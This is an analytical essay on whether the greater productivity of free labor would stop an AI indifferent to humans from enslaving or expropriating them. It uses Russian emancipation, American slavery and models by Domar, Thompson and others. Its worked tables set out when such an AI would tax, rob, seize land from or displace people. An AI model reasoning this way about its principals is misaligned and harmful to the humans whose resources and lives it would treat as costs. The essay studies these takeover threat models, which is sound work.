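# Whether the Productivity of Free Labor Would Protect Humans from an AI That Needs Little Human Work

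## The claim that cooperation pays, and a test of it

People who can turn down a job, change employer and keep their pay generally produce more than forced laborers. Economists have argued this since the eighteenth century, at first about slavery and serfdom. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this that even an AI strong enough to do as it liked with humanity would get more by trading with people than by enslaving or robbing them. If that is right, people would be fairly safe even from an AI that cared nothing for them.

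How far the conclusion holds depends on what people's work is worth to such an AI. That worth changes if a machine can do the same work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, and the question is whether the reassurance still holds in that case.

*Free labor* is work that people may refuse, with the right to change employer and keep their pay. *Coerced labor* is work extracted by force or legal bondage, as in slavery and serfdom. The *free-labor gain* is the extra output people produce when free, as a share of what they produce under coercion. *Expropriation* means taking people's property, land or labor without their consent or fair payment. An *indifferent AI* has no wish to hurt anyone, but it gives human welfare no weight and deals with people only when that serves its other goals.

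### The argument in steps

The argument is that free workers produce more than coerced ones, and that a rational power wants more output, whatever its goals. Such a power would therefore leave people free and trade with them rather than enslave or rob them.

The first step of the argument goes back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith wrote in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* that work by free men "comes cheaper in the end" than work by slaves, even in Boston, New York and Philadelphia, where wages were very high. Smith reasoned that an employer pays for a worker's maintenance either way, through wages or through food and lodging. But a free man managing his own maintenance wastes less than a negligent master or careless overseer managing a slave's. Smith added that good pay makes people work harder.

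The modern version puts more weight on output. *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a post for Windfall Trust, an organization concerned with the economics of AI, bases the case on four mechanisms. Free workers keep what they earn, so they put in more effort, while unfree workers do as little as they can get away with. Free workers also have a reason to invent things, whereas an unfree worker's inventions belong to the owner. They can use wages to find the work where they are usually most useful, and move to it. They can also sign contracts and be held legally liable for harm they cause. Economic historians have estimated the combined effect for Russian serfdom, among other cases.

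That post is about AI workers with human owners, and it recommends giving the AIs rights. In the argument considered here, the AI is the master and people are the workforce. This difference matters because the AI workers in the post are supposed to be enormously productive, which gives everyone a stake in how well they work. We can't simply assume the same of human workers in a world full of capable machines.

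Even where workers are productive, a gap remains between "free labor yields more" and "the master will free them". As Windfall Trust concedes, unfree labor was often immensely profitable for the people who controlled it. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, stated the condition exactly. Write Pf and Ps for the net product of a free worker and of a slave, Wf for the free worker's wage, and Ws for the cost of the slave's subsistence. An owner out for profit frees the slave only if

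Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws.

The extra output from free labor has to exceed the extra pay. Technical progress need not help, because it can raise free wages as fast as it raises the productivity of free workers. Domar's example is Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which made American slavery far more profitable. Abolition can still be in the national interest when the condition fails, because the wages go to members of the nation. But an AI indifferent to humans would count those wages only as a cost, as a slave owner does, even if it ruled the whole economy.

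In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that assigns zero weight to human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson finds that such an AI would often stop short of taking everything, because people with nothing left to gain produce less for it to take later. If it enslaved people, it would feed, heal and educate them as far as doing so raised the long-run yield. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) propose a different arrangement, in which AIs can make contracts and hold property. They expect this to bring peace because, they argue, the gains from trade "far exceed those from war".

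All of these arguments depend on the powerful party wanting something that people make. Thompson's AI wants zinc, which humans produce. Thompson argues instead that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people as a side effect, they might pay it to stop. But if the AI needs nothing people have, it is hard to see what they would pay with. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), quotes their remark that such systems "may simply not need anything from humans".

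Thompson gives a reason to think AI would keep needing human work. An AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave that work to them, because its computing power would have better uses, such as interstellar engineering. This argument relies on comparative advantage, as does most optimism about trade with powerful AI.

### What comparative advantage takes for granted

The *opportunity cost* of using a resource is the value of the best alternative given up. An essay on the economics website Econlib illustrates this with a master weaver and an apprentice. The master is better at every task in the workshop, including winding yarn onto bobbins, but the apprentice winds the bobbins because doing so would take the master away from the loom. The master has an *absolute advantage* in every task, while the apprentice has a *comparative advantage* in winding. A person has a comparative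 advantage in a task if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner, even if they are slower at everything. David Ricardo formalized the idea in 1817.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who does not expect trade to save anyone, gave an example of gains from trade in a 2024 post. In a country called Freedonia, making ten hot dogs takes 6 hours and making fifteen buns takes 4. In Sylvania, each batch takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each country still gets what it wants, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

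The saving comes from differing opportunity costs. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, a Freedonian could make 2.25 buns and a Sylvanian could make 1.5. Both countries therefore gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. In the example they trade at 2, which saves the slower country five hours and the faster one an hour.

Both columns of this arithmetic assume that the two countries exist, each with its own people, fields and kitchens. They leave out what Freedonia loses because Sylvania exists. As Yudkowsky puts it, the calculation depends on the assumption that "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". Working horses had no such guarantee once feeding them cost more than their work was worth. Suppose Freedonia could save three hours of work by using Sylvania's wheat fields itself, but only one hour by trading. It would then gain more from the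 fields than from trade, and the theory of comparative advantage gives no reason not to take them.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that Ricardo's theory does not apply to such cases, rather than that it fails in them. Ricardo compares trade with self-sufficiency, so both parties must own themselves and be able to walk away. In the reply's example, a dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still assign wine and cloth by comparative advantage, since that yields the most of both, but would also decide whether the Portuguese gained anything. Before the conquest they could have refused to take part and supported themselves, but now they would die if they refused. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about labels. Still, the example shows that specialization can be efficient under either trade or conquest, so we cannot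 predict from its efficiency which of the two will happen.

How lopsided the choice could get depends on the gap between the parties. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* works through an extreme case. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, both gain, and the AI uses 10 joules to get a video that it would have needed 20 to make. With the person's 10,000 joules, however, the AI could have made 500 videos.

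In the post's example of a person who makes a hundred videos a day, in a world that lasts one day, the AI would need a one in fifty thousand chance of success before it tried to take the person's energy. This figure leaves out the trade the AI forfeits by trying. A day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules and the person's energy comes to a million, so on the post's numbers the break-even chance is nearer one in a thousand, if the AI loses nothing else by failing. The correction matters little to the conclusion, but it shows that trade does deter the AI, though very little.

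Countries routinely trade peacefully, but *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives some reasons to expect this case to differ. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything, let alone by a factor of hundreds. Much of a country's value lies in its infrastructure and population, and war damages both. Leaders also need their own public's support to go to war. None of these reasons for peace comes from Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, and most would not apply to an AI with cheap machines and no electorate.

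Mohseni argues more generally that exchange may not keep people as well off as they were before AI. Comparative advantage means that they add something to what the AI can produce, but what they add has to exceed the share of resources they need to stay that well off.

### A worked test

The figures in this example are invented. A coerced worker makes goods worth 100 a year and a free worker makes goods worth 150, so the free-labor gain is 50 percent. Each worker has an *upkeep cost* of 40, which is what the resources that keep a person alive would be worth to the AI in their best other use. The AI therefore nets 60 from the coerced worker and 110 from the free one, so it gains more from free labor.

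The *replacement cost* of a person's work is what it costs to have a machine do it. This caps what the work can earn, since no buyer pays a person more than a machine would cost for the same result. If machines can supply the free worker's whole yearly output for 3, that output is worth 3, and the coerced worker's output, which is two-thirds as large, is worth 2. The table also includes an intermediate replacement cost of 50.

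| Replacement cost of a free worker's output | Coerced output is worth | Free output is worth | Coerced, net of upkeep | Free, net of upkeep | Freedom adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can do it | 100 | 150 | 60 | 110 | 50 |
| 50 | 33 | 50 | −7 | 10 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −38 | −37 | 1 |

In the bottom row, freedom still makes workers 50 percent more productive, but that gain is now worth only 1, down from 50, because their work is worth so little to the AI. Each worker, free or not, costs the AI far more than the work brings in.

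The middle row shows the case most favorable to the argument. When the replacement cost is between 40 and 60, free workers cover their upkeep but coerced workers do not, so an AI that wanted human work would have reason to use only free workers. Cheaper machines therefore strengthen the case for freedom over slavery at first, but once the replacement cost falls below 40, they remove the reason to employ anyone.

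A larger free-labor gain would not change the last row. If free people produced ten times as much as coerced ones, the coerced worker's output would be worth 0.3, but the free worker's would still be worth 3, because that is what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The free worker's net result is the replacement cost minus the upkeep cost, so it does not depend on the free-labor gain. We can learn from history how much better people work when they are free, which matters for an AI choosing between free and coerced workers, but not whether such an AI would want workers at all.

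The table also slightly overstates how profitable free labor is for the owner, because it sets a free worker's wage at bare upkeep. The owner in the top row prefers free labor, by Domar's condition, only while that wage stays below 90.

Domar also described a historical route toward the bottom of the table. As a population grows on a fixed amount of land, what an extra worker produces falls to subsistence level. A free man then costs little more to employ than a slave, so owning people becomes pointless and land becomes the valuable asset. In Domar's account, people become free because their labor is so cheap, but they still produce enough to support themselves. Machines could push the value of human work well below that level. An indifferent AI would then have even less reason to enslave people, but that wouldn't give it a reason to leave them their land.

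So far the AI has provided everyone's upkeep, but free people normally support themselves from resources they hold, such as land, savings, or a claim on the power supply. If they do, an AI that trades with them gets something worth 3 at no expense, so trading beats ignoring them, as comparative advantage implies. But suppose those resources are worth 40 to the AI. If it seizes them, it gains 40 and loses the trade worth 3, so it comes out ahead whenever the seizure costs less than 37. Without trade, the threshold would be 40.

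Trade therefore lowers the threshold by 3. The rest of people's protection has to come from what the AI would lose by seizing things, including losses from resistance, damage to the things seized, and punishment by governments or other AIs. Thompson's basic model has the same structure, in that the AI gets a higher payoff from unpunished theft than from trade, and it trades only if humans would find it worthwhile to punish theft.

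Even 3 is a high estimate of the AI's gain, because it is right only if the AI keeps the whole benefit of the exchange. Better terms for people leave the AI with less to lose by ending the trade. If it pays them 2 for their work, it gains only 1 from trading with them, and seizure becomes attractive at any cost below 39.

All these figures are yearly, but a seizure happens once. An AI that discounted the future at 5 percent a year would value a permanent gain of 37 a year at 740 today, so it would accept a one-time cost of up to that amount. A more patient AI would accept a higher cost. Thompson considers an AI's patience good for people, because a patient ruler protects its future income from them. In the bottom row of the table, people provide hardly any income, so a more patient AI has more reason to carry out a seizure.

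Mohseni reaches the same kind of inequality in a bargaining model. People have two sources of leverage over an AI that does not care about them: what it would lose without their contribution, and what they can make it lose if bargaining fails. They stay as well off as before AI only if the two together exceed the share of resources that this standard of living requires. With the numbers used here, 3 plus the AI's losses from seizure must exceed 40. This standard is more demanding than bare survival, but in the model the share people need shrinks as AI makes the resources they hold more productive, so the 40 could fall.

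### Subsistence wage and upkeep cost

The *subsistence wage*, the lowest pay on which a person can stay alive, concerns whether people can live on their pay. The upkeep cost concerns a separate problem, whether the AI would rather have the resources people live on.

Smith thought that wages could not stay below subsistence for long. They had to be somewhat higher than one person's needs, or workers could not raise children to replace them. Smith cites the economist Richard Cantillon's estimate that the poorest laborers must earn at least double their own keep. If pay drops too low, fewer children survive, workers become scarce, and employers bid wages up again. This floor depends on employers running short of workers. With a machine available at 3, they never do, and nothing pushes the wage back up. Smith also wrote that where the funds for paying workers keep shrinking, famine and death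 reduce the population until the remaining funds can support it. Smith thought Bengal under the East India Company was perhaps close to that state.

The two measures can diverge in either direction. A family that owns a farm may find no buyer for its work at any wage and still eat well. The threat to the family is an AI that has a better use for the land and an easy way to get it. A worker may live comfortably on a small wage in a town where the law reserves the surrounding fields for food, because this keeps bread cheap even though the AI would pay far more for the fields than any baker could.

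If the AI is allowed to bid for the fields, the measures converge. The price of food rises toward what the land is worth to the AI, and the subsistence wage rises with it, toward 40. A worker who earns 3 cannot afford to live, even though nobody has broken a law or taken anything by force. In the same market, the family that owns the farm grows rich from the rent as long as it keeps its title to the land.

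## How much more free workers produce than coerced ones

An AI's choice between free and coerced workers would depend on how much more free workers produce and how much of that gain the AI could keep. The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from Russia, where the government freed the privately owned serfs in 1861. Landlords could sell or lease these serfs and had almost full discretion over what the serfs owed in crops or labor. In 1858 serfs made up 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia, but the share varied by province, from 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk to 83 percent in Mogilev. Most other peasants were formally free and paid fixed taxes. Economists can therefore compare provinces where emancipation changed much with those where it changed very little.

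### Russia after 1861

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, made this comparison for 46 provinces. They used grain yields for 43 different years, industrial output for eight, and the heights of army recruits, by year of birth, as a sign of how well children had eaten. Places with more serfs pulled ahead of their earlier trend after 1861, and there was no sign of this before that date.

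Serfdom had not spread at random, so provinces with many serfs might have been about to improve anyway. To address this, Markevich and Zhuravskaya used the state's takeover of monastery land in 1764. Peasants on that land were less likely to become private serfs later, so provinces where monasteries had owned a lot of land had fewer serfs in 1858, for reasons that had little to do with their farming prospects by then. When Markevich and Zhuravskaya used only the differences in serfdom that came from the takeover, the estimated effect on grain was somewhat larger.

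In an average province, the amount of grain harvested for each grain sown rose by 16.5 percent above trend, an increase that would have taken about 39 years of ordinary progress. But only 45 percent of rural people in an average province were serfs, so this figure understates the gain on the land that serfs worked. Scaled up to a province where all rural people were serfs, the gain is about 37 percent of the average yield in 1858, which is the closest estimate of the free-labor gain that these data allow. This scaling is rough because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the share of serfs. Both figures also use yield per seed in place of output per worker, for which there are no consistent records.

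The effect on industry is less certain. Windfall Trust's post on unfree AI workers, by Salib and Goldstein, who also expect contracts with AIs to bring peace, cites a rise of 39 to 86 percent in national industrial output. The two figures measure different things. The 39 percent is the standard estimate for an average province, while the 86 percent comes from the monastery method and is the effect of having 24 percentage points more serfs. For an average province, the monastery method implies that output more than tripled. Markevich and Zhuravskaya think the monastery estimate probably reflects provinces where landlords especially wanted land, and they use the lower estimate in their national totals.

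The figures in the final version differ slightly. *This land is my land* (2018), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that emancipation and the land reform that followed raised output by 16 percent in agriculture and 37 percent in industry, and GDP by 17.7 percent. The draft's GDP figure, about 18 percent, rests on the assumption that services grew as fast as everything else.

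### Why output rose

AEA reports that three-quarters of the effect of emancipation came within ten years. Schooling and better equipment would have taken longer to have such an effect, but the landlord's power to raise a family's dues changed immediately. Under serfdom, a landlord could see from a family's good harvest how much more he could demand the next year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and it gives people a reason to work less than they could. The law of 1861 fixed the dues, so a family could keep whatever it grew beyond them.

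Markevich and Zhuravskaya tested this explanation indirectly. Emancipation should have made little difference where landlords had already kept dues fixed in practice. Nobody recorded which landlords these were, so they looked at how many former serfs agreed to the written terms that replaced the old dues, since agreement was easier where the terms only put existing custom on paper. Grain yields rose significantly in the 25 provinces where about half or fewer had agreed, and showed no statistically significant change in the rest.

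This result counts against the idea that the free-labor gain would keep people free. Serfs with fixed dues still couldn't leave. If fixed dues produced most of the gain in farming, a landlord who could keep a promise not to raise them could have had much of that gain without freeing anyone. An AI might find such promises easier to keep than Russian landlords did. The test is only suggestive, though, because landlords who kept dues fixed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

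Emancipation in 1861 changed planting decisions as well as effort. Each autumn, peasants had to decide how much winter grain to sow and how much land to leave for summer grain, and former serfs' choices began to follow temperatures and market prices more closely. Secure property also mattered. The land reform gave land to village communes, many of which periodically redistributed it among households, so a family had less reason to improve a plot it might lose. The reform canceled nearly half of the gain from emancipation, but it caused no such loss where families kept their plots.

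Free workers can also move to jobs where they are more useful. Many Russian peasants found work in provincial industry, although the communes restricted their movement. An owner also wants to move workers to more productive jobs, but only when the owner profits from the move. Windfall Trust points out that an AI company would hardly let its best models work for a competitor, even if they would be more useful there.

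The evidence on innovation is less direct. Windfall Trust notes that American slaveholders opposed machines that would have greatly reduced the demand for labor. It also cites the economist János Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany, but the two economies differed in many ways besides how free their workers were.

Innovation could still matter most in the long run because its effects compound. In Windfall Trust's example, AI workers with rights eventually consume half of all resources, but people still come out ahead once faster growth has made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If freedom raised growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, reaching that point would take about 71 years. A patient AI could apply the same reasoning to human workers, but only if their inventions added to what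 its machines were already discovering.

### The dispute over American slavery

The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slave plantations in the American South were efficient businesses. In the mid-nineteenth century, enslaved workers in the South produced cotton more efficiently than free workers in the West Indies, Brazil, India and Egypt. Southern farm output fell after emancipation, by one-third between 1860 and 1880 according to several studies cited by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Similarly, Haiti was the most prosperous colony in the Americas under slavery but did not stay prosperous after its war of independence.

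Some of this evidence has other explanations. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attributed the high productivity of southern plantations to biological innovations, such as better cotton plants, rather than to the way owners organized the work. The Civil War may explain some of the difference between 1860 and 1880. Part of the fall in output per person also came from people choosing to work fewer hours once they could. That is a loss if we count only cotton, but they evidently preferred the free time.

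Hornbeck and Logan (2025) accept in *One Giant Leap* that output fell after emancipation, but argue that total costs, including those that enslaved people bore, fell much further. Owners paid to buy, feed and house enslaved people, but not for the exhaustion, the danger or the loss of a life of one's own, so slavery expanded far beyond the point where its output was worth its full cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that an enslaved worker produces 100 a year, of which 40 goes on the worker's keep and 60 to the owner. The conditions are so bad that nobody would accept them for less than 250. Once free, the same person takes a job that produces 70 and pays 70, the lowest wage they would accept for it. Output falls by 30, but the burden on the worker, valued at the lowest wage they would accept, falls by 180, so the country is better off by 150. Hornbeck and Logan call slavery "inefficient theft"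 because owners gained much less than enslaved people lost.

Hornbeck and Logan estimate that emancipation was worth the equivalent of a 4 to 35 percent increase in the productivity of the whole American economy. The low end includes only the extra pay that freed people demanded before they would work in gangs, the closely driven teams that planters used for cotton. The high end uses the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from how much people will give up to reduce their risk of dying. Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that this measure could overstate or understate how much slavery harmed its victims. Even the low end is a large gain, since enslaved people were only 13 percent of the population.

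An indifferent AI would not value any of that gain. In the invented example, an AI that freed a worker it owned would lose the 60 it used to collect and would give no weight to the 180. Hornbeck and Logan's estimates are strong evidence that slavery was a disaster for the economy as a whole, but they assume that a worker produces less when free, so in their estimates the free-labor gain, measured in output alone, is negative.

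Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) modeled the American economy in 1860 and simulated emancipation. In the simulation, farming shrank, but many freed people left for the North and for work in manufacturing and services, and GDP rose by 9.1 percent. This conclusion about output differs from Hornbeck and Logan's largely because the two studies differ on how much freed people benefit from changing jobs. After the Civil War, southern institutions restricted Black workers' movement and held down their wages, which delayed some of the potential gain from better matching of workers to jobs.

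The evidence suggests that free workers produce substantially more than coerced ones where they need to use judgment or can move to better work. It is much weaker for simple, closely supervised work, where force could get more out of people than wages did.

### Who gets the gain

In Allen and colleagues' simulation of abolition, the welfare of enslaved people rises by roughly 1,200 percent, that of free workers falls by 0.7 percent, and slaveholders lose all their profit. The country becomes richer, but the slaveholders, who had the power to free people, become poorer. Their resistance to abolition was therefore consistent with their financial interests, however large the national gain.

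A gain to society restrains a ruler only if the ruler can collect part of it. Suppose a serf family produces 100, needs 40 to live, and hands over 60 to its landlord. If it could keep everything it grows beyond a fixed payment, suppose its production would rise to 137, in line with the rough Russian estimate. A landlord who sets the payment at 70 gains 10, and the family has 67 instead of 40. But if the family is free to leave, competition among landlords for its work may raise its share until its landlord gets less than 60, in which case he would rather fix the payment than free the family.

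A government that taxes the whole country may view emancipation differently than landlords do. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–1856 convinced its government that the country had fallen behind, and only then did it take real steps toward emancipation. It also made the change easier for landlords. Former serfs paid nothing for their personal freedom but had to buy their land, and the state advanced 80 percent of the price as a 49-year loan. The former serfs still gained. AEA reports that, in the final version of the Russian study, people born into their families after emancipation grew 0.78 centimeters taller on average than they would have under serfdom.

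An AI that ruled a whole economy would be more like the Russian state than a single landlord. It could tax free people or trade with them, and so collect some of their extra output. This is the best argument that such an AI would prefer free labor, but it holds only if people produce something the AI values.

### When coercion pays

*The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) revived an old hypothesis to explain why Russian peasants lost their freedom. From the fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and paid many of its soldiers in land, which was of little use without peasants to work it. After 1552, the conquest of the Volga region opened up better soil, and many peasants moved there. Landowners competed for those who stayed, and by the middle of the seventeenth century the government had taken away the peasants' right to leave.

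If good land is free, people can farm for themselves and keep everything they grow. Nobody will work for a landowner for much less, so the landowner is left with almost nothing. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. Where labor is scarce relative to land, landowners can live off other people's work only by stopping them from leaving.

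Scarce labor makes coercion tempting but not inevitable. The northern United States had plenty of land but mostly family farms. The Black Death of 1348 made labor very scarce in England, yet serfdom did not return. Domar had no good economic explanation for this and suggested that English landowners were too divided to get the laws they would have needed.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers an explanation. In its model, an employer can spend money on force, called "guns", to make it worse for a worker to refuse a job. The worker then chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely. The employer pays only for success, and force lets the employer offer less. If force cuts the payment by 1, it saves the employer 0.5 on average when the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 when the worker succeeds nine times in ten. Because force saves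 more when the worker succeeds more often, employers who want more effort use more force.

Coerced workers in the model therefore work harder than they would without coercion, as Fogel and Engerman's evidence suggests, but this does not make coercion efficient. Workers always lose more than employers gain, because force is a costly way to transfer value between them. If force is cheap enough, workers also work so hard that the extra output isn't worth the strain.

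Scarce labor has two opposite effects on the use of force in this model. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes force more profitable. It also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, which makes force less profitable because employers have to give up more to get high effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was stronger in Western Europe after the Black Death. In Eastern Europe, Western buyers wanted grain and workers had few towns to escape to, so serfdom tightened when the population fell. Forced labor also played a major part in Spanish America's mines.

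The kind of work matters too. In the model, employers use more force on more productive workers, so coerced workers have a reason not to learn skills that would make them more productive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why coercion is common in heavy, low-skilled work and rarer where workers need to take care. By the same reasoning, an AI that depended on skilled people would have good reason to keep them free, but people would have much less protection if it mostly needed them to dig or carry.

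### When labor becomes very cheap

Both theories imply that people are most at risk of enslavement when their work is valuable and hard to replace. Those conditions could hold early on, if a powerful AI still needed people for jobs its machines could not do. As machines took over those jobs, the price of what people produce would fall, and so would the return on forcing them to produce it.

Cheap machines might also destroy people's other ways of earning a living, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, people with worse alternatives face more coercion. Falling wages could therefore make people easier to exploit for a time, even as their work lost value. But once their output was worth less than the cost of guarding them, coercing them would lose money.

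Once machines cost less than a person's upkeep, there is no reason to hire free workers either. In Domar's crowded country, landowners still want free workers, who grow enough to feed themselves and pay rent. An AI with cheaper machines would have no use for slaves or tenants, but it might well want the land.

Domar discusses a change of this kind in sixteenth-century England. Sheep need a lot of land and few workers, and sheep farming displaced crops and people. Domar wonders whether an earlier expansion of sheep farming helped end serfdom by making labor less scarce. But by the sixteenth century English peasants were already free, and many landowners could earn more from sheep than from tenants.

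## The case that trade would still protect people

Some writers think an AI would always have a use for people, however good its machines became. In 2007 the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued from comparative advantage that even if AIs became much more productive than people, it would "remain to their advantage to trade with us". That may well be true, but the advantage of trade protects people only if the AI also expects to gain more from trade than from force.

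A common retort to Hall's view is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts argues that people who say this misunderstand why we don't. We can't tell ants what we want or promise them payment, but they could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to cracks, or chasing other insects off crops. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 worth would be enough to draw it away from foraging. For that price the colony could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face the communication problem that keeps us from hiring ants.

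The ants in this example are worth hiring because they eat little and can reach places that people can't. If a gadget cleaned the same floor for 10 cents a day, nobody would pay a colony $5, even if the ants understood the offer perfectly. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood us, we might persuade them to leave the house by putting a plate of honey in the garden, which would save us the trouble of killing them. People could offer an AI the same bargain. But we would have reason to offer the honey only if it were cheaper than poison, and the ants would still lose the house.

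### Punishment, flight and taxation

Thompson makes a more formal case, which starts with people in a strong position and removes their advantages one at a time. At first, people can punish an AI that steals their zinc by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or keeping a bond it posted for good behavior. Since people also lose something by punishing it, an AI could get away with small thefts.

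In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighboring territories. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. To avoid losing that production, the local AI may take only part of what people produce, which Thompson calls skimming.

Competition protects people only if the rival AIs want the newcomers. In the earlier example, where a person's yearly work was worth 3 to an AI and the resources that kept the person alive were worth 40, no AI would compete for people who arrived with nothing but their labor. Competition can also fail to protect people whose labor is valuable. Russian landowners competed for peasants until the government took away the peasants' right to leave, and Thompson accepts that AIs might collude in a similar way.

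In the third case, one AI rules everybody and nobody can leave. Thompson argues that such an AI would still avoid ruining people, because it would have what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest*. A ruler who expects to take a share of everything people produce in the future loses income by ruining them.

Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything this year, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to produce. Let T be what it gets each year from a tax that leaves them a reason to keep working. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what a payment of 1 next year is worth to the AI today. A tax collected every year from now on is worth

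T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d).

Stealing brings in S now and s in every later year, which is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The AI therefore does at least as well by taxing if

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the condition is 90d ≥ 60, so d must be at least 0.67. This is easy to meet, since even an investor who turned down all returns below 50 percent a year would have a discount factor of 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than that, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals does better to skim or steal, except that s is then what it can still take after people have moved production away.

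Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since they might be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI has more reason to steal. A patient one might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax schedule, if that persuaded people to produce more. Russian grain yields rose after the law of 1861 fixed peasants' dues, which makes this plausible.

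In this version of the model, the ruler never trades, because a tax brings in zinc without payment. People's value as taxpayers protects them. Thompson applies the same logic to enslavement.

### Payment in advance

Trade returns in the last and bleakest case, where an overwhelmingly strong AI has only one chance to take anything and therefore has no stake in people's future. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People protect themselves by producing only enough for their own needs, which leaves the AI little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people first and wait for them to produce it.

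Whether the AI pays depends on what else it could do. If E is the value of the zinc it would get by trading, and I is the value of what it would get by ignoring people and doing something else, it trades when its discount factor for the waiting period is at least I/E. If trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. If better machines raise the value of ignoring people to 49, the AI must be more patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.98. Once the value of ignoring people passes 50, it won't trade.

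The threat to produce very little also requires millions of people to stick to it. Thompson's game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI never gets a chance to take back what it paid. That assumption is reasonable if the AI paid in food that people have already eaten, but less so if it paid in machinery or money.

### Displacing people

In all of these cases, people have to produce something the AI values. Thompson defends this assumption for the sole ruler in a footnote, arguing from comparative advantage that the AI has better uses for its computing power than mining zinc.

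In the argument for trade, the AI can trade with people, tax them, skim or steal from them, or ignore them, but it cannot remove them and use the things they live on. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless*, arguing that if AIs could do everything people do with fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to get rid of people and use those resources to produce more AI labor.

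Thompson's model does not include this option, but it is easy to add. Suppose the AI could displace people and work their mines with machines. If the mines still produced zinc worth 100 a year and the machines cost 40 a year to run, the AI would net 60 a year. The table shows what each policy would be worth to the AI today, before subtracting any cost of removing people.

| Discount factor | Tax people (40 a year) | Steal (100, then 10 a year) | Displace people (60 a year) |
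|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 6,000 |

As Thompson argues, a more patient AI prefers taxing people to stealing from them. But patience never makes it prefer taxing people to displacing them, because displacing them brings in 60 every year and taxing them brings in only 40.

Patience can make displacement more likely, because a patient AI would accept a higher one-time cost of removing people. The highest cost an AI would accept rises from 60 at a discount factor of 0.67 to 200 at 0.9 and 2,000 at 0.99. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is shortsighted. But once displacement is possible, a farsighted AI can be just as dangerous.

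With other numbers, people would be safe. A tax of 40 leaves people with zinc that the AI values at 60, so the AI gives up 60 a year to have the mining done. If mining by machine cost more than that each year, the AI would do better to keep the people, however patient it was. To show that the tax base is secure, Thompson would have to show that mining by machine would cost the AI more than the share it must leave to people. That cost includes what the AI would lose by taking computing power away from better uses, but the total may still be too low to protect people.

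Better treatment might help by making people more productive. But if it raised the yearly tax by 37 percent, a rough estimate of the gain from free labor in Russian farming, the AI would collect 55, which is less than the 60 it could get without people.

Someone replying to the reader's comment called perfect substitution "a very big if", because AIs could be better at jobs that are defined too narrowly and still not be perfect substitutes for people. That is a fair reason to expect some work to stay human for a long time, but it gives the AI a reason to keep only as many people as that work requires, which could be far fewer than are alive.

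Thompson argues that the more a self-sufficient AI harmed people, the harder they would try to find a way to bribe it to stop. But the price of the bribe depends on what the AI gains from the harmful activity. If it gains 60 a year, people have to offer something worth more than 60 to it every year, and being desperate does not make them more able to pay. An AI strong enough to ignore the courts might also simply take whatever they offered.

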